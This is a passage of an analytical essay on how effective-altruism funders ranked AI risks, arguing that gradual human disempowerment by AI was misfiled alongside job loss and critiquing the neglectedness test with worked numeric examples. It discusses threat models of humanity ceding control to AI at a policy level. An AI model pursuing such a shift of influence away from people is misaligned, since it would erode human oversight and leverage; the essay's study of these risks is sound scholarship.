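Drago and Laine mostly worry about people who own or control AI, at least in the early stages. Kulveit and colleagues give more attention to the possibility that nobody ends up in charge and influence passes to the AI systems. The two accounts aren't quite independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, reviewed drafts of *The Intelligence Curse*, and both works rely on the example of rentier states.

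### Where the filing went wrong

The misfiling argument combines this mechanism with the way Open Philanthropy sorted AI risks in 2016. It runs as follows.

1. Open Philanthropy sorted risks by how they come about: misuse, accidents, and a remaining category for harm from the widespread use of AI.
2. Structural disempowerment fits the remaining category. Nobody has to intend it, and it can happen even if every AI system works as designed.
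3. Karnofsky judged that category less extreme and somewhat less neglected than the others, but his example was the effect of automation on jobs and inequality.
4. Jobs and inequality are a poor guide to the rest of the category. Lost income has a large field behind it, and governments know several ways to replace it. Lost political leverage had no comparable field, and people who have lost it may be unable to win it back.
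5. So the low rating was never a rating of structural disempowerment, which needed one of its own.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definitions, and step 3 follows from what Karnofsky wrote. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which makes one claim about size and another about crowdedness, either of which could be wrong.

Suppose 5,000 people study income lost to automation and 10 study lost leverage (both figures are invented). A funder who treats both groups as one field will conclude that 5,010 people already work on leverage, about 500 times the true number. On 80,000 Hours' scale, that mistake lowers the problem's score by about 5.4 points, more than the 4-point gap needed to rank one problem above another with some confidence. If returns in both fields follow a square root instead of a logarithm, as they may in new fields, the same difference in headcount changes the value of one more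 researcher only 22-fold. The error would then be about 2.7 points, which is still large but not enough to settle a ranking alone.

Any problem can look neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Thousands of people study unemployment, and perhaps nobody studies it among left-handed claims clerks, but no funder should care about that gap, because whatever helps other clerks helps them too. The misfiling argument therefore needs a reason to treat leverage as a separate problem, beyond the smaller number of people working on it. The best reason is that lost wages and lost leverage need different remedies. Redistribution can fully replace a lost wage, but by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning it may leave citizens with less influence over the state than before.

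Even without a "comparable field," some thinking about the problem existed when Karnofsky wrote, and more appeared soon after. Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of existential risks included a future in which evolutionary pressures slowly erode humanity's potential or its core values. In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a world in which competition from AI makes necessities unaffordable and perhaps leaves people too weak to defend their property rights. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe."

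This weakens the argument a little. A funder who knew Bostrom's list could have considered a slow loss of human influence and deliberately set it aside, which would be a disagreement about priorities rather than a misfiling. But Bostrom's list also shows that some people treated gradual change as a possible existential risk long before 2025. Some now rate that risk very highly. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, who in 2024 put a 50 percent chance on humanity gradually ceding control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction. That is one person's guess, and most people's would be much lower, but nobody gives inequality a similar chance of causing extinction.

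The other categories could hide the problem too. *Alignment is not all you need*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, warns that sorting AI dangers into misuse and misalignment can obscure challenges that would remain even if people solved alignment perfectly. One is that AI able to replace human output gives whoever controls it the world's productive capacity. Such problems possibly count as misuse, according to the post, but people often overlook them. Depending on the list, the same loss of influence could therefore be classed as misuse, classed as widespread use, or left out. Classifying harms by how they begin helps in deciding who might prevent them, but it helps much less in estimating how bad they will get.

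### An early diagnosis

Five years before the gradual disempowerment paper, two researchers noticed a similar fault in how people divided up AI ethics. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the familiar split between "near-term" and "long-term" problems bundles together at least four distinctions:

- Capabilities: whether the problem comes from current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
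- Impacts: whether its effects on society are immediate or far in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand it well or can only speculate.
- Extremity: whether a researcher cares about impacts at every scale or mainly about very large ones.

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree, and a problem can be high on one and low on another. But people tended to use "near-term" for immediate, well-understood problems of any size that involved current AI, and "long-term" for distant, speculative and enormous problems that involved advanced AI. Sometimes a single author switched between distinctions. One career guide, written for 80,000 Hours, defined near-term issues by timing, as those that society is grappling with today, but defined long-term issues by the technology, as those that arise mostly when AI is much more advanced.

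Structural disempowerment fits neither the near-term nor the long-term category of AI problems. It can begin with current systems, which makes it sound near-term, but its worst effects would come later, might be permanent, and are hard to predict. Someone who uses only these two categories has to classify it by one of these features and ignore the others. For example, someone who notices the automation will group it with the loss of clerical jobs.

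Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that confusing long-term capabilities with long-term impacts was already doing damage, because it may lead researchers to neglect the long-term effects of existing AI systems. They asked whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and whether current applications that need large amounts of data might permanently change what people expect of privacy. They also drew a chart with capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other. They put the AI Now Institute in the corner for current systems and immediate effects, and the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford along the edge for long-term effects. They put most of their own work in the region for medium-to-long-term effects of near-to-medium-term AI, and said they chose it mainly because others had neglected it.

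That is almost a neglectedness argument, and it came from close to EA. Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which helped develop the ITN framework. Others in AI ethics took up the point. A summary of the paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) describes the divide as artificial and says it keeps each community from noticing relevant work by the other.

The bundling also makes disagreements harder to resolve. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts didn't expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it coming soon. They really disagreed about whether work on the risk would be important and useful now.

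The diagnosis only partly fits Karnofsky's categories. He sorted risks by cause rather than date, and Prunkl and Whittlestone cite his post as an example of someone openly prioritizing larger effects. They also didn't describe a general loss of human influence or count who was working on it. But their point about labels still applies. When one word stands for several properties, people check one and assume the rest.

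### The revision from inside EA

Some people within EA began to argue for a wider list before the gradual disempowerment paper appeared. Finnveden (2023), in *Memo on some neglected topics*, wrote for the organizers of the Meta Coordination Forum, who wanted to know how far to aim community-building at AI safety and how far at broader skills. Lukas Finnveden named five topics that the usual story about alignment tends to miss:

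- whether AI systems themselves have moral value;
- how to make AI cooperate with people and other AI systems, even if alignment fails;
- whether human institutions could keep up with explosive economic growth;
- how AI could derail human deliberation, for instance through very powerful persuasion;
- what a good future with advanced AI would look like, and how to get there.

He didn't list lost economic leverage as its own topic, but he came close to it under the topic of deliberation. He wrote that if AI systems manage everyone's material affairs, people's competence and beliefs will no longer affect what resources they control, which could remove an important incentive to think clearly. This is the same kind of reasoning as Kulveit and colleagues', applied to how people think, because a good habit depended on a practical need that AI removes.

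Using the ITN framework, Finnveden judged these topics comparable to alignment in importance, more neglected, and probably less tractable, though he found their tractability very unclear. He thought it easy to defend a figure of 10 percent of the future's value for the danger that deliberation goes wrong. He knew of less than ten years of full-time work on that problem within EA, and of nothing very relevant outside it. But he counted only work that considered the problem in the context of very fast technological progress. He said the answer depends on what one counts, so a scholar of propaganda might have given a different number.

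He took especially seriously the objection that people should not spend scarce human hours on these problems now, because solving alignment would soon give them cheap and plentiful AI researchers to work on everything else. He thought this argument was good but not decisive. AI might become very persuasive before it becomes good at defending people against persuasion. Some things also take time even with excellent advice. For example, nations may be unable to agree on a form of global government within a month. And people who expect a decent outcome for everybody may be less desperate to grab power in the meantime.

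In a footnote, he observed that one could count future AI labor as making a problem less important, less neglected or less tractable. The framework has no rule for choosing among these, so someone who agrees with him about every fact could still score these topics quite differently on neglectedness.

In January 2024, the research organization Forethought published Finnveden's follow-up, *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well*. It lists projects other than alignment work, most of which would be valuable even if everyone knew that AI would be aligned. This moved the discussion from topics that needed attention to projects people could start.

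The broadest revision came in October 2025 from William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* he described EA's current menu as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks, and "meta" work on the movement itself. His illustrative replacement has 16 entries. Gradual disempowerment is one of them, next to AI-enabled human coups and the preservation of democracy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person.)

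MacAskill thinks the AI problems outside alignment and biological risk are together at least as big as those two. His evidence that they are neglected is mostly about training and pay. Fellowships train a steady stream of AI safety researchers, and he estimates that a new technical researcher at some companies can earn around $1 million a year, including shares. Many of the new areas have hardly any training programs, and work such as public campaigning pays much less. He also believes these areas particularly reward habits that EA tries to teach, such as a willingness to change one's mind quickly. He would have perhaps 15 percent of people in EA work mainly outside its classic causes for now, rising to 30 percent or more.

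His biggest reservation is that the new areas can't yet absorb many people. They lack the organizations and fellowships that would make joining easy, and he compares them to work on AI takeover in about 2014. So he expects most people to pursue other careers for now and switch when the areas are ready. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely could also reject much of his case, since little else would then matter, though he says that some people who think it much more likely than he does agree with him to varying degrees.

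MacAskill's proposal is limited evidence for the misfiling argument. Gradual disempowerment gets one line in a list that he says is in no order of priority, and he doesn't say why it was missing before. He does explain why the old list has lasted. He writes that very few people are now trying to work out which new areas deserve attention, because most are busy with the problems they already have. If he is right, a quick judgement about a broad category could survive for years without anyone defending it.

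His list also fits the argument, because it has a separate entry for structural disempowerment but none for job loss, algorithmic bias or the market power of platforms.

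## The case that counting attention is the wrong test for social harms

MacAskill's longer list still relies on neglectedness, since he wants EA to add new areas largely because few people work on them. Some critics reject that test because they think the number of people studying a social harm is a poor guide to whether one more person or dollar would reduce it. If they are right, giving structural disempowerment its own category would correct one entry without fixing how the list is made.

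### Attention and power

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she lost her job after refusing to take her name off a paper she had co-written. (She says Google fired her; Google says she resigned.) The paper argued that biases in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, result from a choice to put speed ahead of safety, and Time calls it one of the most influential AI ethics papers in recent memory. A count of effort on algorithmic bias rises with every researcher who takes up that paper. The count doesn't reflect Gebru's loss of a position inside a company that builds the models, because she still works on the problem at an institute she founded.

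*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects many complaints of this kind from critics. It presents an "Ethics" camp and an "Alignment" camp as caricatures and then challenges them, so the list records what people say without endorsing it. According to the critics, people who spent their careers on algorithmic harms struggled to get attention and funding, and some suffered professionally for speaking up. The critics also say that those worried about catastrophe were better at recruiting students and getting sympathizers into influential positions. Some people in the Alignment camp dispute this imbalance. Still, these reports from people in the field are at least a difficulty for the Forum commenters who thought bias already got plenty of attention.

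Even when a powerful person mentions a concern, little may change. On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals, communities and vulnerable populations as well as to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, objects that her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI." He may be reading a lot into one speech. Still, a group can get its concerns onto the agenda and have no say over how officials frame them, and counting the people who work on an issue would not reveal that lack of influence.

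A defender of the ITN framework can answer that one should count net effort, the work for a solution minus the work against it. In practice, people have mostly counted gross effort. The Forum essay *Against neglectedness* points to climate activists who campaign for nuclear power and others who campaign against it. Even if the two sides cancelled each other out, climate change would be less neglected than before under 80,000 Hours' definition. The essay also criticizes 80,000 Hours for listing $8 billion a year of American government spending as a reason in itself not to work on the climate. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, so it leaves out corporate opponents.

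But subtracting opponents' spending from supporters' helps less than one might expect. Suppose a bill would let rejected job applicants demand a review by a person, and its chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all lobbying money. The supporters spend $10 million. If the opponents spend the same, the chance is 50 percent, and another $1 million for the supporters raises it by 2.4 percentage points. If the opponents spend $90 million, the chance is 10 percent, and the extra million adds only 0.9 points. New money then does less than half as much good as when the sides were even, although net effort of minus $80 million makes the problem look extremely neglected. The framework also has no score for a negative number. If the opponents spend only $1 million, the bill will probably pass anyway, and the extra million adds 0.8 points.

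Heavy opposition can therefore explain why a much-studied harm persists, but it need not give a new funder a reason to take on that harm. Opposition probably belongs under solvability, where a funder would ask what the opponents can do and how they would respond to more funding for the other side.

The critics have a good case against quickly inferring that a busy field lacks good opportunities. In a list of 76 British animal charities, *Against neglectedness* found four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which most people in EA would consider by far the most important problem in that field. If fairness research has a similar pattern, with many people measuring bias and very few suing over it, one more lawyer might do a great deal of good even though the field looks full.

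Measuring a field can also change it. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) claims that organizations judged ineffective have lost some of their funding, while others have felt pressure to change their missions to suit the metrics. It adds that animal advocates often mute their objections for fear of alienating funders. If so, a funder can't treat a field's present size and shape as neutral facts, because its own earlier judgements may have helped produce them.

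### When the last dollar does most of the good

*Against neglectedness* also argues that some problems, which it calls "clustered value problems," don't have diminishing returns. Work on them, such as eliminating an infectious disease or inventing a vaccine, does little or no good until it is complete. Somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so the essay concludes that every unit of work is equally valuable, whether it comes early or late.

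In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, the philosopher Antonin Broi uses "systemic interventions" for projects in which later spending is worth more than earlier spending once the total is large enough. He thinks this is more likely where people try to change institutions. A law is the natural example, because it either passes or doesn't.

Suppose a law on automated decisions would do 1,000 units of good and needs up to 100 units of campaigning. The table gives the value of the next unit of campaigning under three assumptions. In the logarithmic column, partial progress does some good, and the total good rises from zero at 1 unit of campaigning to 1,000 at 100 units. In the other two columns, only passing the law does any good.

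| Effort so far | Logarithmic returns | Law passes at exactly 100 units, and only one more unit is coming | Law passes at an unknown point, equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 151 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 units | 21 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 units | 4.3 | 0 | 10 |
| 99 units | 2.2 | 1,000 | 10 |

If returns are logarithmic, a donor should prefer the campaign that has hardly begun. But if a campaign succeeds only at a known threshold, a donor who can add only one unit should look for the campaign that has nearly reached it. That campaign is the most crowded one in the table, so choosing by neglectedness would lead the donor away from it.

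But campaigners seldom know exactly where the threshold is, and Broi accepts that this matters. In the last column, each unit of effort raises the chance of success by one percentage point, so past effort doesn't affect the value of the next unit. Broi adds that further effort might reasonably raise the chance by less and less. For example, if each doubling of effort is equally likely to include the threshold, the expected value of the next unit falls exactly as in the logarithmic column. The ordinary rule can therefore still hold even though the law is all-or-nothing.

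The value of further spending on a campaign depends on what the campaigners have learned. Suppose a law worth 1,000 will pass as soon as the campaign's spending reaches a threshold, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100 units. If the campaign has spent 90 units without success, only ten possibilities remain, so the next unit has a one-in-ten chance of passing the law and an expected value of 100. Campaigners who know that they are three votes short in a legislature have even better information. A funder would have to ask them for it, because a funder can't learn this from their budget.

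How much a donor can spend matters too. Someone with 50 units could take the half-finished campaign over a known threshold and do 20 units of good per unit of effort, against about 3 under logarithmic returns. Smaller donors would need to coordinate. In Broi's example, two people with one unit of resources each do 2 units of good in total if both back a reform, and 1 if both back an easy project. One person acting alone does 0.6 on the easy project and nothing on the reform, so people who consider only what their own money can do will choose the easy project.

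Donors have a way around this. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, suggests a contract under which each person pledges, say, $5,000 to a campaign that needs $10 million. The campaign collects the money only if the pledges reach that total. Otherwise the donors keep their $5,000 and get a bonus of $200 each, so they lose nothing by pledging. (Somebody has to stand ready to pay the bonuses, which would come to nearly $400,000 if the campaign fell one donor short.)

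Increasing returns don't clearly favor present-day harms over catastrophic risks either. One example in *Against neglectedness* is research on friendly AI, which might do little good if even a small mistake in the final design led to disaster. If that's right, counting alignment researchers is as poor a guide as counting people who work on bias. In the comments, someone replying on behalf of 80,000 Hours said that such complications probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing the order, and that the organization's overall judgement already allowed for them. That may be true, but then the published scores leave out part of the reasoning. Broi argues only that people who assume diminishing returns might fail to recognize a systemic intervention that beats EA's current projects, and he doesn't claim to have found one.

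### Separate problems with a common cause

The same worry about reform has a longer history in philosophy, where it is called the institutional critique. Its proponents argue that EA treats the symptoms of bad institutions as a list of separate problems and leaves the institutions alone. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review of MacAskill's 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, Srinivasan writes that EA "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it." She lists deep sources of misery that the book doesn't address, including international finance, racial and gender-based subordination, and the exploitation of labor.

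A funder who ranks projects separately for each harm could overlook one that addresses a common cause. Suppose a law on automated decisions would cost $10 million to pass and do 4 units of good each for job applicants, people on benefits and sellers on online marketplaces. For each group, a narrower project would do 5 units for the same money. The funder would reject the law in all three rankings, although it would do 12 units of good for $10 million and each narrower project would do 5.

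Rankings also tend to assume that projects don't interfere with one another. Broi discusses a worry that when a charity provides a service in place of the state, the poor people most able to lobby the government take their complaints to the charity instead. Something similar could happen if a foundation paid lawyers to appeal wrong decisions by a benefits program. The people best able to campaign against the program would get their money back, and the program would keep making mistakes in everyone else's cases.

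*Effective Altruism and Its Critics* adds an argument about persistence. EA aspires to be cause-neutral, changing its focus as the evidence changes and as other people take up previously neglected problems. The campaigns against slavery and for civil rights, by contrast, stuck to their goals. Iason Gabriel thinks this gave them specialist knowledge and supporters who admired their integrity, kept them going when the odds looked bad, and helped them notice opportunities that others might have missed. If success also depends on crossing a threshold, this could be a serious problem for EA, because a funder who leaves as soon as a field fills up might leave shortly before it wins.

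The usual reply is that none of this counts against EA's principles. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with those principles. He thinks whether people should work for institutional reform depends on what the evidence suggests would do the most good, and he allows that they might have to spend most of their time and money on it. Srinivasan had already conceded much of this. She saw no reason in principle why EA couldn't support even an anti-capitalist revolution, though she doubted that anyone could estimate the value of joining one.

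Berkey also observes that EA already supports efforts with a low chance of success, since it funds work to prevent catastrophes that may never happen. So its supporters can't dismiss a reform merely because it will probably fail. Many of the critics favor reforms that are unlikely to succeed but think work on existential risk is misguided, and he doubts they have a principle that supports both attitudes.

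Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed Berkey about the paper, asks whether a doctor should still treat a wounded soldier instead of just protesting against the war. Christopher Freiman uses a similar case in which children are drowning in a lake, and a volunteer can either save some of them as a lifeguard or join a crew building a fence. If the fence will go up without her, or won't go up even with her, she should be a lifeguard. This seems right for one volunteer, but a foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year may be able to pay for the whole fence. The argument therefore fits small donors much better than a foundation of that size, which is the funder that matters most here.

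Freiman favors political causes that pass the ITN test, such as money for pandemic prevention. He prefers neglected causes partly because they meet less opposition. Voters notice when their medicine gets more expensive, but they won't notice if the government moves a small share of its budget to preventing pandemics, so hardly anyone will resist. I doubt this carries over to AI, where companies that would lose money from a rule could fight it hard even if no voter noticed it.

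EA's defenders also dispute how critics describe the movement. In *Effective altruism*, Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) reply that Gabriel more or less equates EA with utilitarianism applied to global health projects backed by randomized trials, when it is much broader. Work on AI risk supports their point, since nobody could run a randomized trial of preventing an AI takeover.

Berkey's reply works as a defense of the principle, but it doesn't show that people who follow it will find the best reforms, which is what Broi questions. The funder in the invented case could correct her mistake by adding the law to the list as one project with three benefits, and the framework would then favor it. But she would first have to think of it. A theory that connects the three harms might prompt her to, and the institutional critics say, roughly, that EA lacks such a theory.

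### People who have already lost influence

Some critics would object to treating disempowerment as a future problem. Suppose a benefits program wrongly stops a disabled man's payments. The staff can't explain or change the decision, and his savings run out before the appeal is decided. The critics would say he has already been disempowered, because an institution that controls much of his life no longer responds to anything he does.

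Bristow and colleagues report a related charge, that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first." They also note that using the word "safety" only for extinction implies that biased policing isn't a matter of safety for the people it affects. The charge about elites is a guess about motives, and even if true, it wouldn't make extinction any less likely. The point about language is better. A person's influence over an institution depends partly on whether she can challenge its decisions, and many people can't.

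The same concern also arises in discussions of AI safety. In its account of a workshop that the philosopher Seth Lazar helped organize, Stanford Ethics in Society says that much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a good deal. It also asks how people could stay engaged with the rules that guide the training of AI systems, as citizens do when they challenge a constitution through lawsuits or civil disobedience. That question applies equally to current benefits programs and far more capable future systems.

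Like the misfiling argument, this view holds that losing money and losing influence are different harms, and that a funder who looks only at the first will miss something important. But the misfiling argument keeps the neglectedness test and corrects how harms are sorted, while the critics group bias and lost leverage together again. If biased decisions already are disempowerment, then everyone who works on bias also works on disempowerment, so the problem no longer looks neglected. Someone who accepts the critics' claim therefore can't also argue for more funding on the grounds that few people work on lost leverage, and has to either reject counting as a test or find another reason.

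One can also accept that the man has lost power and still think his situation differs from structural disempowerment, because other people can help him. A judge can overturn the decision, a journalist can write about it, and voters can remove the minister responsible, because the state still needs their cooperation. If nearly everyone had lost that kind of leverage, nobody could win it back for him. The critics can fairly answer that help available in theory may never reach him, and that he is among the people least able to wait for it.

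How much extra his claim should count is a question about values. Gabriel suggests that EA organizations adjust their analysis for people who give more weight to the worst off. A funder could do this within the framework by multiplying the scale of the harm by, say, five. That would reverse the ranking if his problem trailed by a factor of four, but not if it trailed by a factor of a hundred.

Some critics would refuse to name any multiplier, perhaps because they think he has a right to challenge the decision, and rights, as Gabriel describes them, can't simply be added up and traded against other people's gains. On this view, a ranking by total good done per dollar leaves out the main thing. But a funder who can't defend everyone's rights at once has to choose where to start, and knowing whom others already defend would help.

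## Did neglectedness do the excluding, or did scale and scope?

In their own documents, funders mostly gave reasons other than neglectedness for turning down work on present-day harms. They thought these harms were too small or lay outside their chosen subject, and in the earliest case they hadn't looked closely. They wrote about neglectedness mostly to explain why they worked on AI catastrophes. Critics and defenders of the neglectedness test both tend to assume that funders also used it to turn down present-day harms. The actual reason matters for structural disempowerment because misjudging the size of a problem is a different mistake from miscounting the people working on it.

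### A concern that staff had not examined

In 2015, the year before Karnofsky ranked the effects of widespread use below misuse and accidents, Open Philanthropy published a "shallow investigation" of AI risk. These brief investigations help it decide what to study further. Staff had picked the topic because the stakes seemed high and few philanthropists seemed to be paying attention. They discussed two dangers at length: people losing control of advanced AI systems, and governments or other groups using AI for war, cyberattacks or surveillance. A short paragraph on other concerns mentioned "technological disemployment," meaning jobs lost to machines, and the legal and moral standing of AI systems. The only reason staff gave for stopping there was that they had "not examined closely" any of these concerns. They wrote that they might do so later, but none of their six questions for further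 research was about jobs.

So the first recorded reason is that nobody had looked into the subject. Staff didn't claim that economists had it covered. When they mentioned that others had done little work on a danger, they treated that as a reason for interest. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu who advised them, suggested that AI able to run a country's military strategy might be one of the most understudied and serious risks.

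Another adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student at Stanford, came close to describing structural disempowerment. He started from the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in a market full of automated traders. He warned that as such systems become more complex, people may lose the ability to understand them or step in. That "could lead to a loss of sovereignty" if autonomous systems take over executive functions in government or the economy.

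Staff put Steinhardt's warning under loss of control of advanced agents, in the same list as arguments about superhuman AI. That was reasonable, because he attributed the problem to opaque systems. If people lose influence because they can't follow what the software is doing, then making it easier to understand would give some of that influence back, and he and Amodei recommended research on making machine decisions more understandable. But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, a perfectly transparent system could do the same damage, because the insurer can ignore its former clerks whether or not they understand the program that replaced them.

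This complicates the misfiling argument. In 2015 Open Philanthropy counted lost jobs among the issues it hadn't examined, and one version of lost influence among those it cared about most. It had noticed that influence could be lost, but connected this to only one of its causes.

### What the first grants paid for

Nobody had yet left automation to other fields in early 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for research proposals to be funded with part of a $10 million gift from Elon Musk. The topics ranged from computer science to law, ethics, economics and education. Under economics, the institute invited work on labor market forecasting, labor market policy, and the question "How can a low-employment society flourish?"

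The Future of Life Institute chose 37 of the nearly 300 teams that applied and planned to give them about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Two of the winning projects listed in its *$11M AI safety research program launched* are mainly about work. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, got $69,000 for a conference on AI and the future of work. Michael Webb, a PhD student at Stanford, planned to study the best tax policy for a transition to a fully automated economy. *AI Researcher Michael Webb* (Kumar, 2016) lists his grant as $76,318. The two grants add up to about 2 percent of the money. A center for AI strategy under Nick Bostrom got $1.5 million, roughly ten times as much as both combined.

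Webb studied a conflict between technological progress and redistribution. As machines take over more work, the government has to support more people who can't find any, so it has to tax the remaining productive people more heavily. Higher taxes discourage the effort that progress depends on. Webb wanted to find a path of taxes and subsidies that would avoid this conflict. His project assumes a government that will adopt the best policy once an economist has found it, and the argument about lost leverage gives a reason to doubt that. So even the automation research that the funders paid for was about lost income.

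A third project was closer to Steinhardt's worry. Michael Wellman proposed to study how automated traders, which act faster than any person can react, might destabilize financial markets. He called their dominance in some markets a fait accompli and hoped to design market rules and monitoring tools to make their trading safer.

The 2 percent is weak evidence about motives. The funders didn't publish the rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel turned down many labor projects or received only a few. The institute had also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may explain why both labor grants were small.

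Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the round because the good proposals needed more money than Musk's gift allowed. In Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), staff welcomed the variety of the winners, including "managing the economic impacts of AI" among the approaches, and thought it was too early to be confident about which research would matter. The four directions they named as especially promising were all about making AI systems more reliable or forecasting AI's future. But if they thought labor economics was too crowded to fund, this was a natural place to say so, and they praised the panel's choices instead.

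### From variety to a narrower subject

In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI program, said the neglectedness of AI risk still looked "really high" because few other funders had joined during the previous year. When someone in the audience asked how AI would affect employment, he said he didn't have a good answer. He wondered whether self-driving trucks might provoke a sudden reaction from the American government, and called that "a question we would like to fund to answer." He was interested in truck drivers mainly because their unemployment might influence what governments did about AI.

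Dewey also showed a chart of energy use during the Industrial Revolution, in which wood and other traditional fuels shrink to a small share of the total. He expected a similar shift in human influence, with most of what people do in the world going through AI systems, "hopefully acting on our behalf." Kulveit and colleagues see that shift as the danger itself, while Dewey saw it as the setting in which somebody might misuse the systems or the systems might not do what their operators intended. He foresaw that a government or company far ahead in AI might change how the world distributes resources and rights, and he classed that as misuse.

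So within two years Open Philanthropy's staff had placed parts of the problem under loss of control and misuse, both of which they took very seriously. A loss of influence that nobody intends and that happens through systems working as designed didn't fit well in either category. That left it in Karnofsky's remaining category, which had the lowest priority.

The Future of Life Institute narrowed its subject soon afterwards. In 2018 it gave out $2 million more of Musk's money in ten grants, for topics such as learning human preferences and preventing a race between AI developers. None was about labor markets. In *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018), co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna said the first round had supported diverse topics and the new one was "more narrowly focused on research in AGI safety and strategy." Her reason concerns scope,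 and she didn't say that other people were covering the dropped topics.

### A platform proposal with numbers

For online platforms the best evidence comes from two people who wanted EA to work on them. In May 2019 Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, proposed a new problem for the movement: the software that chooses which posts, videos and products people see. Companies tune it to increase clicks and time spent, which match only weakly what users care about. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon wanted software that would serve what users would choose with more information and more time to think. (Their concern was harm to users and society, so they had little to say about the commission a marketplace charges its sellers.)

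They also estimated all three ITN factors, which hardly anyone on either side of the bias debate had done. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time each year. If better recommendations would improve that time by 1 percent, people lose 1 million years of healthy life annually to the present ones. They counted thousands of people working on recommender systems in general but probably fewer than 100 working full time on this problem. They thought another 100 people might solve much of it, perhaps all, within a few years.

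They added a second row of scores for how much this work might help make far more advanced AI safe, because they thought the two problems shared technical questions. The last row below breaks down the total of 27 that they quote from 80,000 Hours for AI risk. They used a figure of $10 million a year for spending on AI risk, which gives a neglectedness score of 8. The solvability score of 4 is what is left of the total after subtracting the other scores.

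| | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems, direct harm | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Recommender systems, help with advanced AI | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |
| AI risk | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |

Scored on direct harm, recommender systems come within two points of AI risk on neglectedness and score higher on solvability, but they score seven points lower on scale, a factor of about 3,000. Even if the whole world spent only $100,000 a year on the problem, which would give it the maximum neglectedness score of 12, its total would be at most 27, which would only tie with AI risk. Vendrov had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything," and they shouldn't decide a grant. But they do show that scale put platforms behind when somebody applied the framework sympathetically.

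Vendrov and Nixon nevertheless thought neglectedness was the most serious objection to their proposal, because of expected future effort more than the current headcount. They argued that companies would invest heavily in better recommenders once someone showed they were practical and profitable, so a donor could only make this happen sooner. Their middle estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring this forward by three years. If the loss of healthy life stopped at that point, each year of one person's work would save between 20,000 and 100,000 years of healthy life. That would be an extraordinary return by most standards, but it depends on a 1 percent figure they chose because it seemed conservative.

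Forum readers received the post warmly, and it won one of the Forum's monthly prizes. The most substantial objections in the comments were about whether the harm existed. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, checked the four links cited as evidence of harm. Two were news articles, one was a paper about what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and one was a paper on phones that didn't single out recommendations. He was unsure whether there was a major problem. He argued that without a specific problem to fix, nobody could tell whether a given change would help or harm. For example, people might use a recommender that understood plain language to collect stories about how awful their political opponents are. He also argued that anyone who mainly wanted to make advanced AI safe should work on that directly.

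Shah also asked why altruists should do better than the companies' own staff, unless the companies' incentives conflicted with users' interests. A Netflix employee made a similar point, that Netflix earns money from subscriptions and so has a reason to give people what they will pay for. Both comments concern who else would do the work. Another reader thought the post understated how neglected the problem was, because almost everyone he discussed it with admitted overlooking it.

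In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of specific harms was "quite weak and speculative," though they didn't think their main argument depended on it. Work on the subject continued, within EA and outside it. *Short term AI alignment as a priority cause*, another Forum post, suggested that better recommenders could direct donors to effective charities and help people with mental illness. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues 2021), which Vendrov and Nixon wrote with three other researchers, describes cases in which companies had modified real systems. Those cases slightly support the idea that some of this work would happen anyway.

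The 2019 proposal also contains a warning that its commenters mostly passed over. Vendrov and Nixon worried that solving the platform problem might have a harmful side effect. Good recommenders might make people trust AI too much, and decisions would then pass to machines in "a slow but unstoppable trend towards the elimination of human agency." They didn't give this much larger danger a row in their table, so it didn't affect the scores.

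### Transformative or out of scope

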